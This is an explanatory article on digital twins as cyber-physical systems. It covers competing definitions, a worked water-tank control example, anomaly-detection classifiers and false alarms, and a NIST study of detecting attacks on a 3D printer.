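# Digital twins as cyber-physical systems, and why their machine-learning classifiers can be attacked

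## The physical entity, the virtual counterpart and the data links

A digital twin is a virtual counterpart of one particular physical thing, such as a jet engine, a production line or a patient's tumour. The twin changes as data about that thing come in. Engineers build twins to estimate the condition of equipment they cannot easily inspect and to forecast how it will behave. Some twins also help control the equipment, either by sending it commands or by advising its operator. The idea developed in product engineering and aerospace, and researchers have since proposed twins of farms, hospitals, nuclear reactors and ice sheets.

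Many twins contain a classifier, a model that assigns each input one of a set of labels, such as normal or faulty. It is well documented that small, calculated changes to the input can often make a classifier that learned from data assign the wrong label. Earlier researchers had raised this concern about medical images and road signs, and *A White-Box Adversarial Attack Against a Digital Twin* (Patterson, Parmar and colleagues, 2022) extended it to the twin of a vehicle. How much this matters depends on where the twin's readings come from, what the software does with them, and whether the result ever controls a physical part such as a valve or a brake.

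Patterson and colleagues give the usual description of a twin as a physical entity, a virtual counterpart and the data connections between them. Hill (2024), in *Digital Twins for Solar System Exploration*, identifies the same elements in the definition of the Digital Twin Consortium, an industry body. Matta and Lugaresi (2024), in *An Introduction to Digital Twins*, follow a five-element scheme that counts the stored data and the services offered to users as separate elements. The three-part version is enough for most purposes, provided that one distinguishes between the two directions of the connection, which have different functions.

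The sensing link carries measurements from the physical entity to the virtual counterpart. These measurements come from sensors, which convert physical quantities such as pressure or temperature into signals that a computer can read. The command link runs in the opposite direction and lets the virtual counterpart's outputs change the physical entity, either automatically or through a person. An automatic command link ends in an actuator, a device such as a valve, motor or heater that turns a signal into a physical effect.

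### From a 2002 slide to NASA's definition

Most histories of the digital twin start with a slide that shows both links. Michael Grieves presented it to people from industry at the University of Michigan in December 2002, as part of an effort to set up a centre for product lifecycle management. That discipline tries to keep all the information about a product together, from design through manufacture and use to disposal. *Digital Twin* (Grieves and Vickers, 2017) reproduces the slide, which shows a real space, a virtual space, a flow of data from real to virtual, a flow of information from virtual to real, and a row of virtual sub-spaces. The sub-spaces stand for copies on which engineers can run tests that would ruin a prototype, such as one that blows up a rocket, and a new copy costs almost nothing.

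The slide was titled "Conceptual Ideal for PLM" and did not contain the words "digital twin". Grieves taught the idea in 2003 as the Mirrored Spaces Model and later wrote about it as the Information Mirroring Model. He took the present name from the way his co-author John Vickers, of NASA, described it. This account, by Grieves and Vickers themselves, contradicts Matta and Lugaresi, who credit the name to Grieves's presentation. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) dates the term to about 2010, when Vickers was co-leading work on NASA's technology roadmaps, and a timeline in NASA slides also puts the words beside a 2010 roadmap. In the abstract of a talk, *Digital Twins and Living Models at NASA*, NASA traces the idea back to the Apollo programme and the simulators that its engineers used to work out what had happened to Apollo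 13 after an oxygen tank exploded. That claim is about the practice, since the name came decades later.

Grieves and Vickers define a digital twin as a set of "virtual information constructs" that completely describes a manufactured product, from the atomic level up to its overall geometry. Ideally, anyone could learn from the twin whatever an inspection of the product would reveal, but no existing twin comes close to being that complete. The definition also covers products that nobody has built yet, so Grieves and Vickers distinguish the prototype twin, which holds the information needed to make a type of product, from the twin instance, which stays linked to one individual product throughout its life. *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (Voas, Mell and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards institute NIST, draws a similar distinction between a machine-readable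 definition of a type of object and the instance that software creates from it. A data link needs a particular physical object to connect to, so from here on "twin" means an instance.

A 2012 NASA roadmap by Shafto and colleagues, quoted by the National Academies, calls the twin "an integrated multiphysics, multi-scale, probabilistic simulation of a vehicle or system". Multiphysics means that the simulation computes interacting effects, such as heat and mechanical stress, together. Multi-scale means that it can represent a small crack as well as the wing around it. Probabilistic means that it returns a range of outcomes with their likelihoods rather than a single number. In the roadmap, the simulation uses physical models, sensor updates and the history of the fleet "to mirror the life of its flying twin".

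The phrase about a single flying twin came from a practical difficulty that Glaessgen and Stargel described the same year in *The Digital Twin Paradigm for Future NASA and U.S. Air Force Vehicles*. Engineers certified and maintained aircraft largely by relying on statistics about materials and assuming that service conditions would resemble test conditions. Future vehicles were to be lighter, carry higher loads and last longer in harsher surroundings, and Glaessgen and Stargel doubted that averages would be adequate for them. They proposed combining a very detailed simulation with the vehicle's on-board health monitoring, its maintenance history and the records of the whole fleet. Some of those records are free text, and FedTech's *Digital Twin Technology* (2019) mentions text mining as one way fleet data reach the twin.

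Unlike Grieves's slide, the 2012 NASA definition has no explicit path back from the simulation to the aircraft. The National Academies committee added one in its definition, which requires a virtual representation that is updated with data from the physical twin, can predict, and informs decisions. The definition's closing sentence makes the two-way interaction central. Experts still disagree about how much of this a model must have to count as a digital twin. The version of the NASA definition that Patterson and colleagues quoted for their vehicle omits the word "flying".

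### What the sensors measure and what the twin computes

Measurements may come from sensors on or inside the equipment, and from cameras, satellites, manual inspections and operating logs. The National Academies count these observing systems as part of the physical counterpart, which is sensible because sensors drift, age and break like other components. The number of sensors and data channels varies widely. Each General Electric jet engine has about 100 sensors, according to MITRE's *Understanding and Utilizing Digital Twins for NAS Research* (2022), and engineers treat a mismatch between the sensor data and the engine's twin as a sign that the engine needs servicing. Patterson and colleagues' vehicle data had 15 channels, including fuel-use rate and accelerator pedal position.

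Even a hundred sensors leave most of an engine unmeasured. Nobody can measure the length of a crack inside a turbine blade during a flight, so it has to be inferred from temperature, vibration and speed readings. In a set of slides, Kapteyn, who works on the mathematics of twins, formally assumes that the true physical state is not directly observable. Much of a twin's work is estimating that state.

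To do that, the virtual counterpart needs a record of the physical entity. According to Grieves and Vickers, a twin instance may hold an annotated three-dimensional model of the particular item, lists of its present and past components, the manufacturing operations and test results, and a service record. It also holds past and present operating states taken from sensor data, and predicted future states. An industrial plant keeps much of its operating record in a historian, a database of past measurements and commands. Engineers consult it after a fault, and it is also a natural source of training examples for a classifier.

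The computing part is a model or a set of connected models. Matta and Lugaresi divide these into two broad types. Model-based twins describe how the equipment works, using physical equations or a simulation of parts moving through a factory. Model-free twins find patterns in past data without such a description, which suits processes that are hard to write down, such as semiconductor manufacturing. A single twin can use both. A detailed physical simulation is often too slow to keep up with the equipment, so engineers may replace it with a surrogate model, which is a fast learned approximation of the simulation. Pyrialakos and Willcox let the twin choose among models of different resolution as it runs, balancing uncertainty against the computation required.

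Three terms from the National Academies help in understanding any of these models. A parameter represents an attribute of the equipment, such as its geometry. A state is a quantity the model solves for over time, such as temperature or position. The twin uses parameters and states to compute quantities of interest, which are figures relevant to a decision, such as the flying hours left before a part needs replacing.

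### What travels along the links, and how often

On the sensing link, software combines readings from several sensors, adjusts the model's parameters until its output matches the data, and estimates states that no sensor measures. The National Academies list classification and detection among the mathematical forms these tasks can take. A twin's classifier therefore often sits between the incoming data and the conclusions drawn from them.

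The command link from the twin can carry a direct control signal, a schedule, a recommendation or an instruction to point a sensor somewhere else. Voas and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the user makes a high-level change and the twin works out the detailed commands, much as a passenger gives a self-driving car a destination and leaves the steering to it. Matta and Lugaresi report a wide consensus that the path from equipment to twin must be automated, but none that the path back must be. Their examples of the path back range from a machine tool whose cutting settings change automatically after a quality inspection to an operator who starts a production line changeover by hand.

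How often a twin must exchange data with its physical counterpart depends on how fast the equipment can change and how soon a decision has to follow. The Digital Twin Consortium's definition, which Voas and colleagues quote, requires only synchronisation "at a specified frequency and fidelity". A twin that helps to steer a vehicle or a wind farm has to exchange data in real time. A twin for engine maintenance can wait until the aircraft has landed, and a twin of a tumour can wait until the patient's next scan. The National Academies accept all of these as feedback loops. A drone's twin needs relatively frequent exchange. UT Austin's *Developing a Digital Twin* describes one that combines on-board sensor data with physics-based models of every component to predict the aircraft's health in real time and help decide whether to change the route during the flight.

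### Why a twin with both links is a cyber-physical system

In a cyber-physical system, computation and networks monitor and control a physical process, whose behaviour feeds back into the computation. Modern cars and chemical plants are examples. A payroll program runs on a network and has real effects, but it is not a cyber-physical system because its feedback loop does not include a physical process.

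A twin with both links fits the definition because its outputs change the process that produces its next inputs. Let x be the state of the equipment at some moment, y the sensor reading and u the command. The reading y depends on x, and the command u depends on y and on what the twin has stored. The next state depends on x and u, so the next reading depends on the command the twin has just sent. *A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale* (Kapteyn et al., 2020) builds its mathematics on this dependence and treats the equipment and its twin as two coupled systems.

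A digital twin's classification errors can change the data it receives next. If a twin labels a healthy pump as faulty and stops it, the next reading is accurate, but it comes from a stopped pump. When a program that sorts photographs labels a cat as a dog, the error has no effect on the next photograph.

The loop between a twin and its physical counterpart can include a person. When an engineer services a jet engine because its sensors and its twin disagree, the next flight supplies data from the repaired engine, so the loop closes in days instead of milliseconds. Weather forecasting is harder to classify. MITRE counts it as a use of the twin concept because forecasters feed current observations into models of terrain and atmosphere, but forecasts do not change the weather. They can change where observers look next, and the National Academies include changes to the sensors among the effects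 a twin may have on the physical side. Even so, a forecasting model is at most a weak example of control.

This kind of feedback predates digital twins. The National Academies point to model predictive control, a long-established method in which a controller repeatedly simulates the near future of a process and picks the best next action. A twin adds a lasting record of an individual object, such as a particular engine with its replaced blades and service history.

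### A water tank and its twin

A small invented example shows all the parts at work. A tank with vertical walls and a base of 2 square metres supplies water to a plant. The water level must stay between 500 and 800 millimetres, because the outlet pump may draw in air below that range and the tank may overflow above it. Water flows in at 2.4 cubic metres an hour and out at 2.0, so the tank gains 0.4 cubic metres an hour. This raises the level by 200 millimetres an hour, so the water takes an hour and a half to rise from the bottom of the safe range to the top.

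A level sensor sends a reading every three minutes, and flow meters measure the water in both pipes. The actuator is a motorised valve on the inlet. A controller sits between the twin and the valve. Controllers are devices that compare a measured value with a target and drive an actuator to reduce the difference. Here the twin sets a target rate of inflow, and the controller opens or closes the valve until the inlet meter shows that rate.

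The twin's model of the tank is one line of arithmetic:

next level = present level + (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ base area

The base area is a parameter, the level is the state, and the quantity of interest is the time left before the level leaves the safe range. When the level is less than half an hour from reaching a limit, the twin changes the inflow target, lowering it to 1.6 cubic metres an hour if the level is rising towards 800 millimetres and raising it back to 2.4 if the level is falling towards 500 millimetres. Because the level changes by 200 millimetres an hour in either direction, it should swing between roughly 600 and 700 millimetres.

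At noon the twin estimates that the level is 700 millimetres and rising. Exactly half an hour remains, so the twin sends no command. At the present rate the level rises 10 millimetres in three minutes, so the twin predicts 710 millimetres for 12:03.

At 12:03 the sensor reads 712. The reading travels over the plant network to the twin, and the historian stores a copy. The twin subtracts its prediction from the measurement and gets a difference, called the residual, of 2 millimetres. Ripples on the surface and sensor noise can easily cause a residual of a few millimetres. A classifier takes the recent residuals and returns the label "normal". If it had returned "faulty", the twin would have held back its command and called an operator.

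Since the label is "normal", the twin updates its estimate to 711 millimetres, the midpoint between prediction and measurement. A more careful design would give more weight to whichever is usually more accurate. The estimate is 89 millimetres below 800, a gap that will close in just under 27 minutes at 200 millimetres an hour. The rule now applies, so the twin sends the controller a new inflow target of 1.6 cubic metres an hour. The historian records the command, and the controller begins to close the valve.

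Suppose the valve moves at once. The tank now loses 0.4 cubic metres an hour, and the twin predicts 701 millimetres for 12:06, instead of the 721 it would have predicted without the command. In this cyber-physical loop, the twin used the last reading to issue a command that will change the next reading by about 20 millimetres.

An operator could be part of the command link. The twin would display "reduce inflow to 1.6", and a person would decide whether to enter the new target. This would make the link slower. Some delay is acceptable here, because each minute adds only a little over 3 millimetres to the level. But if someone shut the inlet completely while the plant went on drawing 2.0 cubic metres an hour, the level would fall by a metre an hour and go from the top of the safe range to the bottom in 18 minutes.

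A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence it or extract information from it. For the tank, these include the level sensor and flow meters, the network that carries their readings, the controller and its valve, and the operator's screen. A plant with no twin would have most of these. The twin adds its stored figure for the base area, its rule, its classifier, and the records in the historian if the classifier was trained on them.

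## When a model counts as a digital twin

The software for the water tank receives its readings automatically. Its outputs can also reach the valve automatically, or an operator can type in the new target. Many engineers would call the software a digital twin in both cases. Under a classification common in manufacturing research, it is a digital twin only if its outputs reach the valve automatically.

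### Digital models, digital shadows and digital twins

In 2018, Kritzinger and colleagues proposed classifying virtual counterparts of physical objects by whether data flow automatically in each direction between the two, regardless of how detailed or accurate the counterparts are. As Matta and Lugaresi quote the classification, a digital model represents an existing or planned object without "any form of automated data exchange" between the two. A digital shadow adds an automatic flow from the physical entity to the virtual counterpart. In a digital twin, the data flows are "fully integrated in both directions".

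In *5-Dimension Cross-Industry Digital Twin Applications Model and Analysis of Digital Twin Classification*, Newrzella, Franklin and Haider (2021) explain that people transfer data by hand in both directions for a digital model, but only from the digital side back to the physical one for a digital shadow. A technician who reads the tank's level off a gauge every hour and types it into a simulation is using a digital model. If a sensor sends the level instead, the simulation becomes a digital shadow. It becomes a digital twin when its output also sets the inflow target automatically, though its equations may be the same in all three cases.

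Newrzella and colleagues cite several later works that adopted these categories, but not everyone applies them in the same way. Newrzella and colleagues take "fully integrated" to mean that commands travel back automatically, although the phrase does not mention automation. Tello and Degeler (2021), in *Digital Twins*, use the same three names with a looser test. Their digital model exchanges no data with its counterpart, their digital twin exchanges data in both directions, and either the twin or its human users may take the resulting actions. By that test, the tank with an operator still has a twin. Researchers who agree that a twin needs a two-way flow can therefore still disagree about whether a particular plant has a twin.

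Data can flow automatically or not in each of the two directions, which gives four combinations, but Kritzinger and colleagues named only three. They left out the case where data flows automatically only from the virtual side to the physical side. An example is a computer-controlled milling machine that cuts a part from a stored three-dimensional model and sends no measurements back to the model. Anyone who altered the file would alter the part, yet the file is not a digital model, shadow or twin in this scheme.

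### What the published definitions require

Standards bodies and industry groups mostly define a twin by synchronisation, which means keeping the virtual state in step with the physical one. The Digital Twin Consortium's (2020) definition requires only synchronisation at a specified frequency and fidelity. The builder chooses the frequency, so once a month could be enough. The definition does not specify which way the data flow or whether the flow is automatic, so a digital shadow can easily meet it.

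The Digital Twin Consortium revised its definition in October 2024, according to Informed Infrastructure's *Digital Twin Consortium Unveils Updated Definitions* (2024). The current version, in the Consortium's *Digital Twin Definition*, requires "synchronized interaction". The word "interaction" suggests influence in both directions, but the definition does not specify whether the software must control anything or whether a person may make the changes instead. It uses a separate name, digital twin prototype, for models not yet synchronised with the real thing. The Consortium's *A glossary of digital twins and digital twin technology* lists observational frequency and interventional frequency as separate terms. Separate terms would suit a twin that takes readings every second but changes a setting once a day.

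The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has two relevant standards. One of them, ISO 23247, is a framework for digital twins in manufacturing, and its first part is *Automation systems and integration* (2021). It covers workers, materials and products as well as machines. Its introduction describes a twin that monitors one of these by constantly updating data about it, and lists anomaly detection among the things twins help with. Real-time control is one of seven listed applications, along with off-line analytics, predictive maintenance and video surveillance, so a manufacturing twin apparently doesn't have to control anything.

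ISO/IEC 30173 (2023), a joint standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets out vocabulary for all industries. It defines a twin as a digital representation whose data links let the digital and physical states converge at a rate that suits the purpose. Either state can move towards the other. The tank's software corrected its estimate of the level after a sensor reading, and the valve closed to match when the software set a lower inflow target.

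The standard does not clearly require the second kind. Its introduction mentions managing the physical side only "when necessary", and according to a note, a twin has "some or all" of a list of capabilities that includes connection, analysis and simulation. The thing represented may itself be digital, in which case the pair would have no physical process and would not be a cyber-physical system. Designing Buildings' *The ISO answer to what is a digital twin* reports that several attempts to bring interested parties together failed for lack of a shared definition before the British standards body adopted this one in 2024.

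The US National Academies' definition also requires prediction and two-way interaction, though a person may complete the feedback loop. A live display of the tank's level would therefore fail the Academies' definition but could meet the Consortium's 2020 definition. Matta and Lugaresi regard prediction as useful but not strictly necessary.

Working engineers seem to have pictured something close to such a display. In a late 2018 survey by AMRC, a manufacturing research centre in Sheffield, 85% of the engineers agreed that a digital twin would replace or complement applications that display and report information in real time. AMRC itself describes a twin's output as actionable information sent to "a system or human observer".

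In February 2025 Voas and colleagues, writing for NIST, concluded that there was still "no agreed-upon definition" of a digital twin and left standards organisations to write one. They quoted the Consortium's 2020 wording, which the Consortium had replaced four months earlier. Their own simplified definition is broader than any of the others. It covers the virtual representation of any real-world entity, concept or notion, with no condition about data or synchronisation, so it would include an architect's drawing on a computer.

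### NIST's four uses

Voas and colleagues also sort twins by four broad uses, which correspond roughly to the categories of Kritzinger and colleagues.

| Use | Example | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing a static model | Walking through a naval vessel in virtual reality | Digital model |
| Running a simulation and viewing the result | Showing how a wing bends under changing loads in flight | Digital model |
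| Monitoring in real time | Detecting faults in a running car engine | Digital shadow |
| Command and control in real time | Commanding trains from an operations centre | Digital twin |

A static model or a simulation can be built before the physical object exists. Monitoring needs a real object with sensors on it, which is why Voas and colleagues call monitoring fundamentally different from simulation. Command and control needs links in both directions between the object and the model.

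The train example shows that a system can transmit data automatically while a person makes the decisions. Someone in the operations centre decides that a train should stop, and the software turns that decision into detailed commands and transmits them. Because the data travel back automatically, the system can count as a twin under the stricter classification, even though a person makes every important choice. A system whose software made every choice would still be a shadow if an operator had to copy its instructions into a control panel.

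### Hard cases

**An offline simulator.** An engineer uses a simulation of the tank to choose the size of its overflow pipe, then closes the program. This is a digital model, and it also falls outside the Consortium's definition and ISO/IEC 30173, because nothing synchronises it with a real tank. Some researchers would still call it a digital twin. Enders and Hoßbach, whose survey Newrzella and colleagues summarise, included "no connection" among the forms of connection that a twin may have.

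The case is harder to classify if the engineer keeps the program and types in the latest readings every Monday. Kritzinger and colleagues would still call it a digital model, because a person enters the data. Under the Consortium's 2020 definition, once a week could count as the specified frequency. The National Academies' example of a tumour's twin raises the same difficulty, because someone may have to load each scan by hand.

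Suppose the tank's software displays recommendations such as "reduce inflow to 1.6", and the operator always enters the recommended value a minute later. The level would peak about 3 millimetres higher than under automatic control, and the two arrangements would be hard to tell apart from the historian's record of the level alone. Kritzinger and colleagues would nevertheless call the operator's version a digital shadow and the automatic one a digital twin. Matta and Lugaresi's account fits this case better because it allows the return path to be manual or delayed, and an operator who follows every recommendation without checking it only adds a delay to the loop.

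When a twin's software sends a command only after an operator presses a button, it is unclear whether the data flow back to the physical system counts as automatic, because the decision is partly human but the transmission is automatic. Newrzella and colleagues describe another scheme, by Uhlenkamp and colleagues, which divides data flows into manual, semi-automated and fully automated. This twin fits the middle level, but so do very different designs. One system might discard a command that nobody approves, while another might carry it out unless somebody objects within a minute. On a night shift with one busy operator, the second system would behave much like a fully automated one.

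Patterson and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on vehicle data and called it a digital twin. Being a neural network doesn't disqualify it, since Matta and Lugaresi accept twins that consist of patterns learned from past data. Newrzella and colleagues point out that twins mirror only the features their purpose requires, so it matters little that such a network represents only part of a vehicle.

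The connection to a particular vehicle is harder to establish. A trained network holds a summary of past data and has no information about what any vehicle is doing now unless someone supplies current readings. If it runs only on recorded files, it is a digital model under the strict classification. If its training data came from many vehicles, it is closer to what Grieves and Vickers call a digital twin aggregate, which combines data from many individual twins to make predictions about a whole class of product. The same network could serve as the classifier inside a shadow or a twin if it were connected to a moving vehicle.

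A heat exchanger transfers heat from one fluid to another without mixing them, as a car radiator does. A learned surrogate model of one might take the flow rates and inlet temperatures and return the outlet temperatures in a fraction of a second. The surrogate imitates a simulation, which usually describes the exchanger as designed, but real equipment changes. Voas and colleagues give this as one reason to be cautious about trusting twins, since physical objects decay even when idle and an unsynchronised twin does not reflect that decay.

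Suppose a clean exchanger cools oil from 90°C to 60°C, but after a year of use, deposits on its tubes let it cool the oil only to 66°C. A surrogate trained on simulations of the clean exchanger will still predict 60°C. That surrogate is a digital model of a type of exchanger. If software compares each prediction with the measured temperature and corrects the surrogate for the deposits, the result is a digital shadow of one particular exchanger. Coraddu and colleagues, whom Newrzella and colleagues cite, proposed a similar live diagnosis of marine growth on ships. If the software also opens the cooling-water valve to bring the oil back to 60°C, the system is a digital twin. The surrogate could be the same network in all three cases, and the same altered input could mislead it.

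### What the choice of definition means for security

According to Newrzella and colleagues, an operator told Bruce Bailie, a digital officer at Siemens, to "talk about the functionality of what you're providing and not 'digital twin'". That is good advice for a security review too, because the label describes how data move, whereas the harm from a false output depends on how the output is used.

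The label is somewhat useful for judging security, because someone who takes over a twin with a command link can control the equipment remotely. Voas and colleagues add that the twin's high-level controls are easier to understand than raw control signals, so an intruder would need less knowledge of the plant. The intruder could also operate the equipment while the screen showed nothing unusual. A digital shadow has no such controls, so a plant that needs only monitoring can remove this route of attack by using a one-way connection.

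The remaining route of attack is to mislead the people who rely on the display. Voas and colleagues warn that an attacker could change the displayed status of an object and so lead an operator to damage it or injure people nearby. They present this as a possibility and cite no incident. For example, the tank's software might be only a shadow, and the real level might be 780 millimetres. A false display shows 510 and falling, so the operator raises the inflow to 2.4 cubic metres an hour. The real level now rises at 200 millimetres an hour and passes the safe limit of 800 in six minutes. The attacker doesn't need to touch the controller or the valve, because an authorised operator gives a genuine command.

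Another program, instead of an operator, can act on a shadow's output. Voas and colleagues note that one twin may supply its representation of an object to other twins and digital systems, so a fault in one can corrupt the others. A shadow of a pump might send the label "faulty" to a scheduling program, which then switches production to a different line. The shadow has no command link, but its output automatically affects the machinery through the scheduling program. Someone who classified each program separately could miss this connection.

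A more useful question is therefore who or what acts on the output, and how directly. For the engineer choosing an overflow pipe, weeks of design work and perhaps a colleague's review could catch a false result before anything is built. For the surrogate that controls a cooling valve, a false result can take effect within seconds. The dashboard and the system with an approval button fall between these cases, and exactly where depends largely on what else the operator can see. An operator with a window in the side of the tank can compare the display with the water, but if the only other source is a second screen that uses the same sensor, it will show the same false level.

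## What classifiers do inside a digital twin

Software computes a label, such as "normal" for the water tank, in several steps. It cuts the stream of readings into windows and predicts the readings in each window. It subtracts the predictions from the measurements to get residuals, reduces the residuals to a single score, and compares the score with a threshold to choose a label. The label then triggers an action, such as calling an operator, or lets a planned action go ahead.

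### From sensor readings to a score

A window is a run of consecutive readings that the software judges together. Ten of the tank's level readings would cover about half an hour. A longer window makes slow changes easier to detect, but the software takes longer to detect a sudden fault.

For the tank, the prediction step is one line of arithmetic. *AgenticTwin* (Hasan, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model instead. Its twin monitors temperature, dew point and relative humidity at a weather station. It predicts all three from earlier readings, the time of day and the season, and physical rules keep the predictions consistent with each other. The classifier receives the measurements and predictions as well as the residuals. The extra information is useful because a residual of zero would not be reassuring if the tank's level were 850 millimetres.

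Hasan and colleagues train their classifier on four kinds of sensor fault. In a spike, one or a few readings jump. In a drift, the error grows slowly. A stuck sensor repeats one value, and in a replay, old recorded readings replace current ones. Suppose the tank's level sensor sticks at 650 millimetres while the water keeps rising by 10 millimetres between readings. The twin predicts 660, so the first residual is −10 millimetres. As before, the twin moves its estimate halfway towards the reading, to 655. It then predicts 665, so the next residual is −15, and the one after that is −17.5. This run of growing negative residuals suggests a fault that a single reading of 650 would not reveal.

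To judge several residuals at once, the software has to combine quantities with different units. A common method is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of residuals lies from its normal average, relative to how much the residuals normally vary:

distance = √( (r − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − m) )

r is the column of residuals, and m is their average in normal operation, which is close to zero if the twin's model is good. S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each residual normally varies and how strongly the residuals vary together, and S⁻¹ is its inverse. Engineers can estimate S from past data in the historian. The T turns the column into a row.

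The formula becomes much simpler when the residuals vary independently. One divides each residual by its standard deviation, which is a measure of its normal spread, then squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. Suppose the tank's level is 12 millimetres above the prediction and the inflow is 0.10 cubic metres an hour above it. If the standard deviations are 4 millimetres and 0.05 cubic metres an hour, then:

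distance = √( (12 ÷ 4)² + (0.10 ÷ 0.05)² ) = √(9 + 4) ≈ 3.6

With a threshold of 3, the label is "abnormal". Neither residual exceeds that threshold alone, since the level is exactly 3 standard deviations from its prediction and the inflow is only 2.

The assumption that the two residuals are independent may not hold for a real tank, because extra inflow raises the level. If the residuals tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.5, the same pair gives a distance of 3.1, since a high level is less surprising when the inflow is also high. With a correlation of −0.5, the distance would be 5.0.

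There are many other ways to get a score. *Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of artificial intelligence in digital twins, lists methods based on the distance to similar past examples, on probability models and on several types of neural network. One of these networks, the autoencoder, compresses its input and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on normal data tends to rebuild unfamiliar data badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as the score.

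### The cost of false alarms

A classifier's false-alarm rate is the share of healthy windows that it labels abnormal. A system that judges one window a minute judges 1,440 a day, so a 1% rate produces about 14 false alarms a day, or more than 400 a month. If the tank develops one real fault a month, the operator has to find it among those false alarms, and may well have stopped checking by then. The tank's twin also holds back its command whenever the label is "faulty", so each false alarm interrupts control.

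The threshold of 3 in the tank example gives roughly this rate. If the two residuals are independent and follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, about 1.1% of healthy windows have a Mahalanobis distance above 3. Raising the threshold to 4.3 would cut the false alarms to about one a week. But the classifier would then label the distance of 3.6 "normal", and would miss the fault if a real one had caused it.

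Another remedy is to call the operator only after two abnormal windows in a row. If each window had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, this would also reduce false alarms to about one a week. In practice, neighbouring windows often overlap, so one odd reading can make several windows in a row look abnormal. The rule also delays the response to a real fault.

### Four jobs for a classifier

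An anomaly detector has two labels, normal and abnormal. It can learn from normal operating data alone, which most working plants produce in large amounts. But the operator cannot tell from an alarm what has gone wrong.

Fault diagnosis identifies the cause of a problem. For the tank, the labels might be "leaking pipe", "stuck valve" and "drifting sensor". Su and colleagues describe a neural network that diagnoses faults in real time in the bogies (the wheeled frames under the carriages) of high-speed trains. A fault-diagnosis classifier usually needs labelled examples of every fault. If a new fault occurs, the classifier may give it one of the existing labels, and the technician may then check the wrong part.

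Intrusion detection tries to determine whether someone is interfering with the system. It may use network traffic, physical measurements or both. Measurements alone are often ambiguous. For example, the water level in the tank is lower than the twin predicts if the tank leaks, but also if an attacker makes the outflow meter read too low, because the twin then expects more water to remain.

A classifier can also approve or block an action before anyone carries it out. Its input is the proposed command and the twin's forecast of the result. Suppose the tank's level is 750 millimetres and someone requests an inflow of 3.6 cubic metres an hour. With an outflow of 2.0, the level would rise by 800 millimetres an hour and reach the safe limit in less than four minutes, so the classifier should block the request. Some twins of computer networks check proposed changes to settings in a similar way.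 A mistaken approval is harder to recover from than a mistaken diagnosis, which a technician may discover on opening the machine.

### Labels and continuous outputs

Many learned models in twins predict a value from a continuous range instead of a class. The heat exchanger's surrogate model, for example, returned an outlet temperature. *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023) describes an experimental control system that uses both kinds of model and is connected to a nuclear plant simulator. One twin detects malfunctions in the plant, and another chooses a control action in response. For individual components, a classifier labels the state as steady or changing, and a separate model forecasts the numerical values of the component's inputs and outputs.

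A threshold turns a continuous output into a label. The oil leaving the heat exchanger with deposits on its tubes was 6°C hotter than the surrogate's prediction of 60°C. If engineers decide that a residual above 4°C means "fouled", the surrogate and the threshold together form a classifier. They could also apply a threshold to a forecast. If the tank's twin predicts that the level will reach 805 millimetres in half an hour, and the limit is 800, the label is "overflow likely".

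An error in the surrogate changes the label only if it moves the residual across the threshold. If the surrogate predicted 61°C instead of 60°C, the residual for oil at 66°C would fall from 6 to 5 and the label would still be "fouled". For oil at 64.5°C, the same error would reduce the residual from 4.5 to 3.5 and change the label to "clean". A surrogate's average error is therefore a poor guide to how often the labels will be wrong, because that also depends on how much of the data lies near the threshold.

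### Detecting attacks on a 3D printer

In *Digital Twin-Based Cyber-Attack Detection Framework for Cyber-Physical Manufacturing Systems* (2023), Balta, Pease and colleagues from NIST and the University of Michigan tried to distinguish attacks from ordinary faults on an off-the-shelf 3D printer, which builds objects in layers by pushing melted plastic through a heated nozzle. The nozzle's target temperature alternated between 205°C and 210°C every five layers. A program on a separate computer read the temperature and sent new heater settings over a network every half second.

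Balta and colleagues call each part of the detection software a digital twin, although they accept that one could treat the whole set as a single twin. One part prepares the data and computes residuals. Another raises an alarm if the temperature differs from its target by more than a fixed limit, which they set wide to avoid false alarms. If that alarm does not go off, a learned detector checks the data for smaller deviations.

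The detector uses one-class support vector machines, one for each target temperature. Each one learns a boundary around examples of normal data, so it needs no examples of faults or attacks. To score a new reading, it adds up the reading's similarities to stored normal examples, giving some more weight than others. It labels the reading abnormal if the score is below a learned threshold.

A nozzle warming up from 205°C to 210°C is at neither target, so this detector would raise an alarm every time the target changed. Balta and colleagues solve this with a model of the heater, which uses recent temperatures and heater commands to estimate the nozzle's state just before the change began. The detector then checks that earlier state instead of the current one.

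The software checks abnormal data against a set of rules, based on expert knowledge, about how the printer behaves during expected faults. One rule requires the temperature to return close to its target within a certain time. If the data satisfy all the rules, the software labels the event an expected anomaly. Otherwise, it labels the event an attack and passes it on for further analysis. NIST's *How Digital Twins Could Protect Manufacturers From Cyberattacks* describes this as a process of elimination, with a human expert making the final decision.

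Under this scheme, "attack" means that no rule explains the data. A harmless fault that nobody has yet described gets the same label, and an expert then has to write new rules for it. Balta and colleagues count a miscalibrated sensor as a "non-malicious attack". The software can therefore alert an operator to something unexpected, but it can't determine whether anyone intended it.

The researchers staged two faults by cooling the nozzle with a fan and by slowing the heater's response to imitate months of wear. They staged two attacks by adding either a constant error or a regularly rising and falling error to the temperature readings. They recorded the data and later replayed them to the detection software. They expect a live version to perform about as well, but they did not test one.

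At first the detector raised many false alarms on normal data. Balta and colleagues widened its boundaries, which made it less sensitive, and then trained two more support vector machines to recover some of that sensitivity. The final version raised very few false alarms on the normal data they show. Without the step that works backwards, the detector labelled all the temperature changes abnormal.

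The final version also handled the faults well. It labelled data from the slowed heater as normal or as an expected anomaly, never as an attack, and the researchers report that it identified the fan correctly in all their data. Its results on the attacks were mixed. It detected the constant error as an attack while the temperature was steady, but labelled the data normal while the temperature was changing between targets. With the rising and falling error, it labelled two periods of about 50 and 40 seconds as expected anomalies, because the readings resembled those from the worn heater.

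According to NIST, the system correctly distinguished the attacks from the normal anomalies. That is fair for each staged event as a whole, but not for every reading. Balta and colleagues plot their results but give no detection or false-alarm rates, so a factory could not use the study to estimate how many false alarms to expect in a day.

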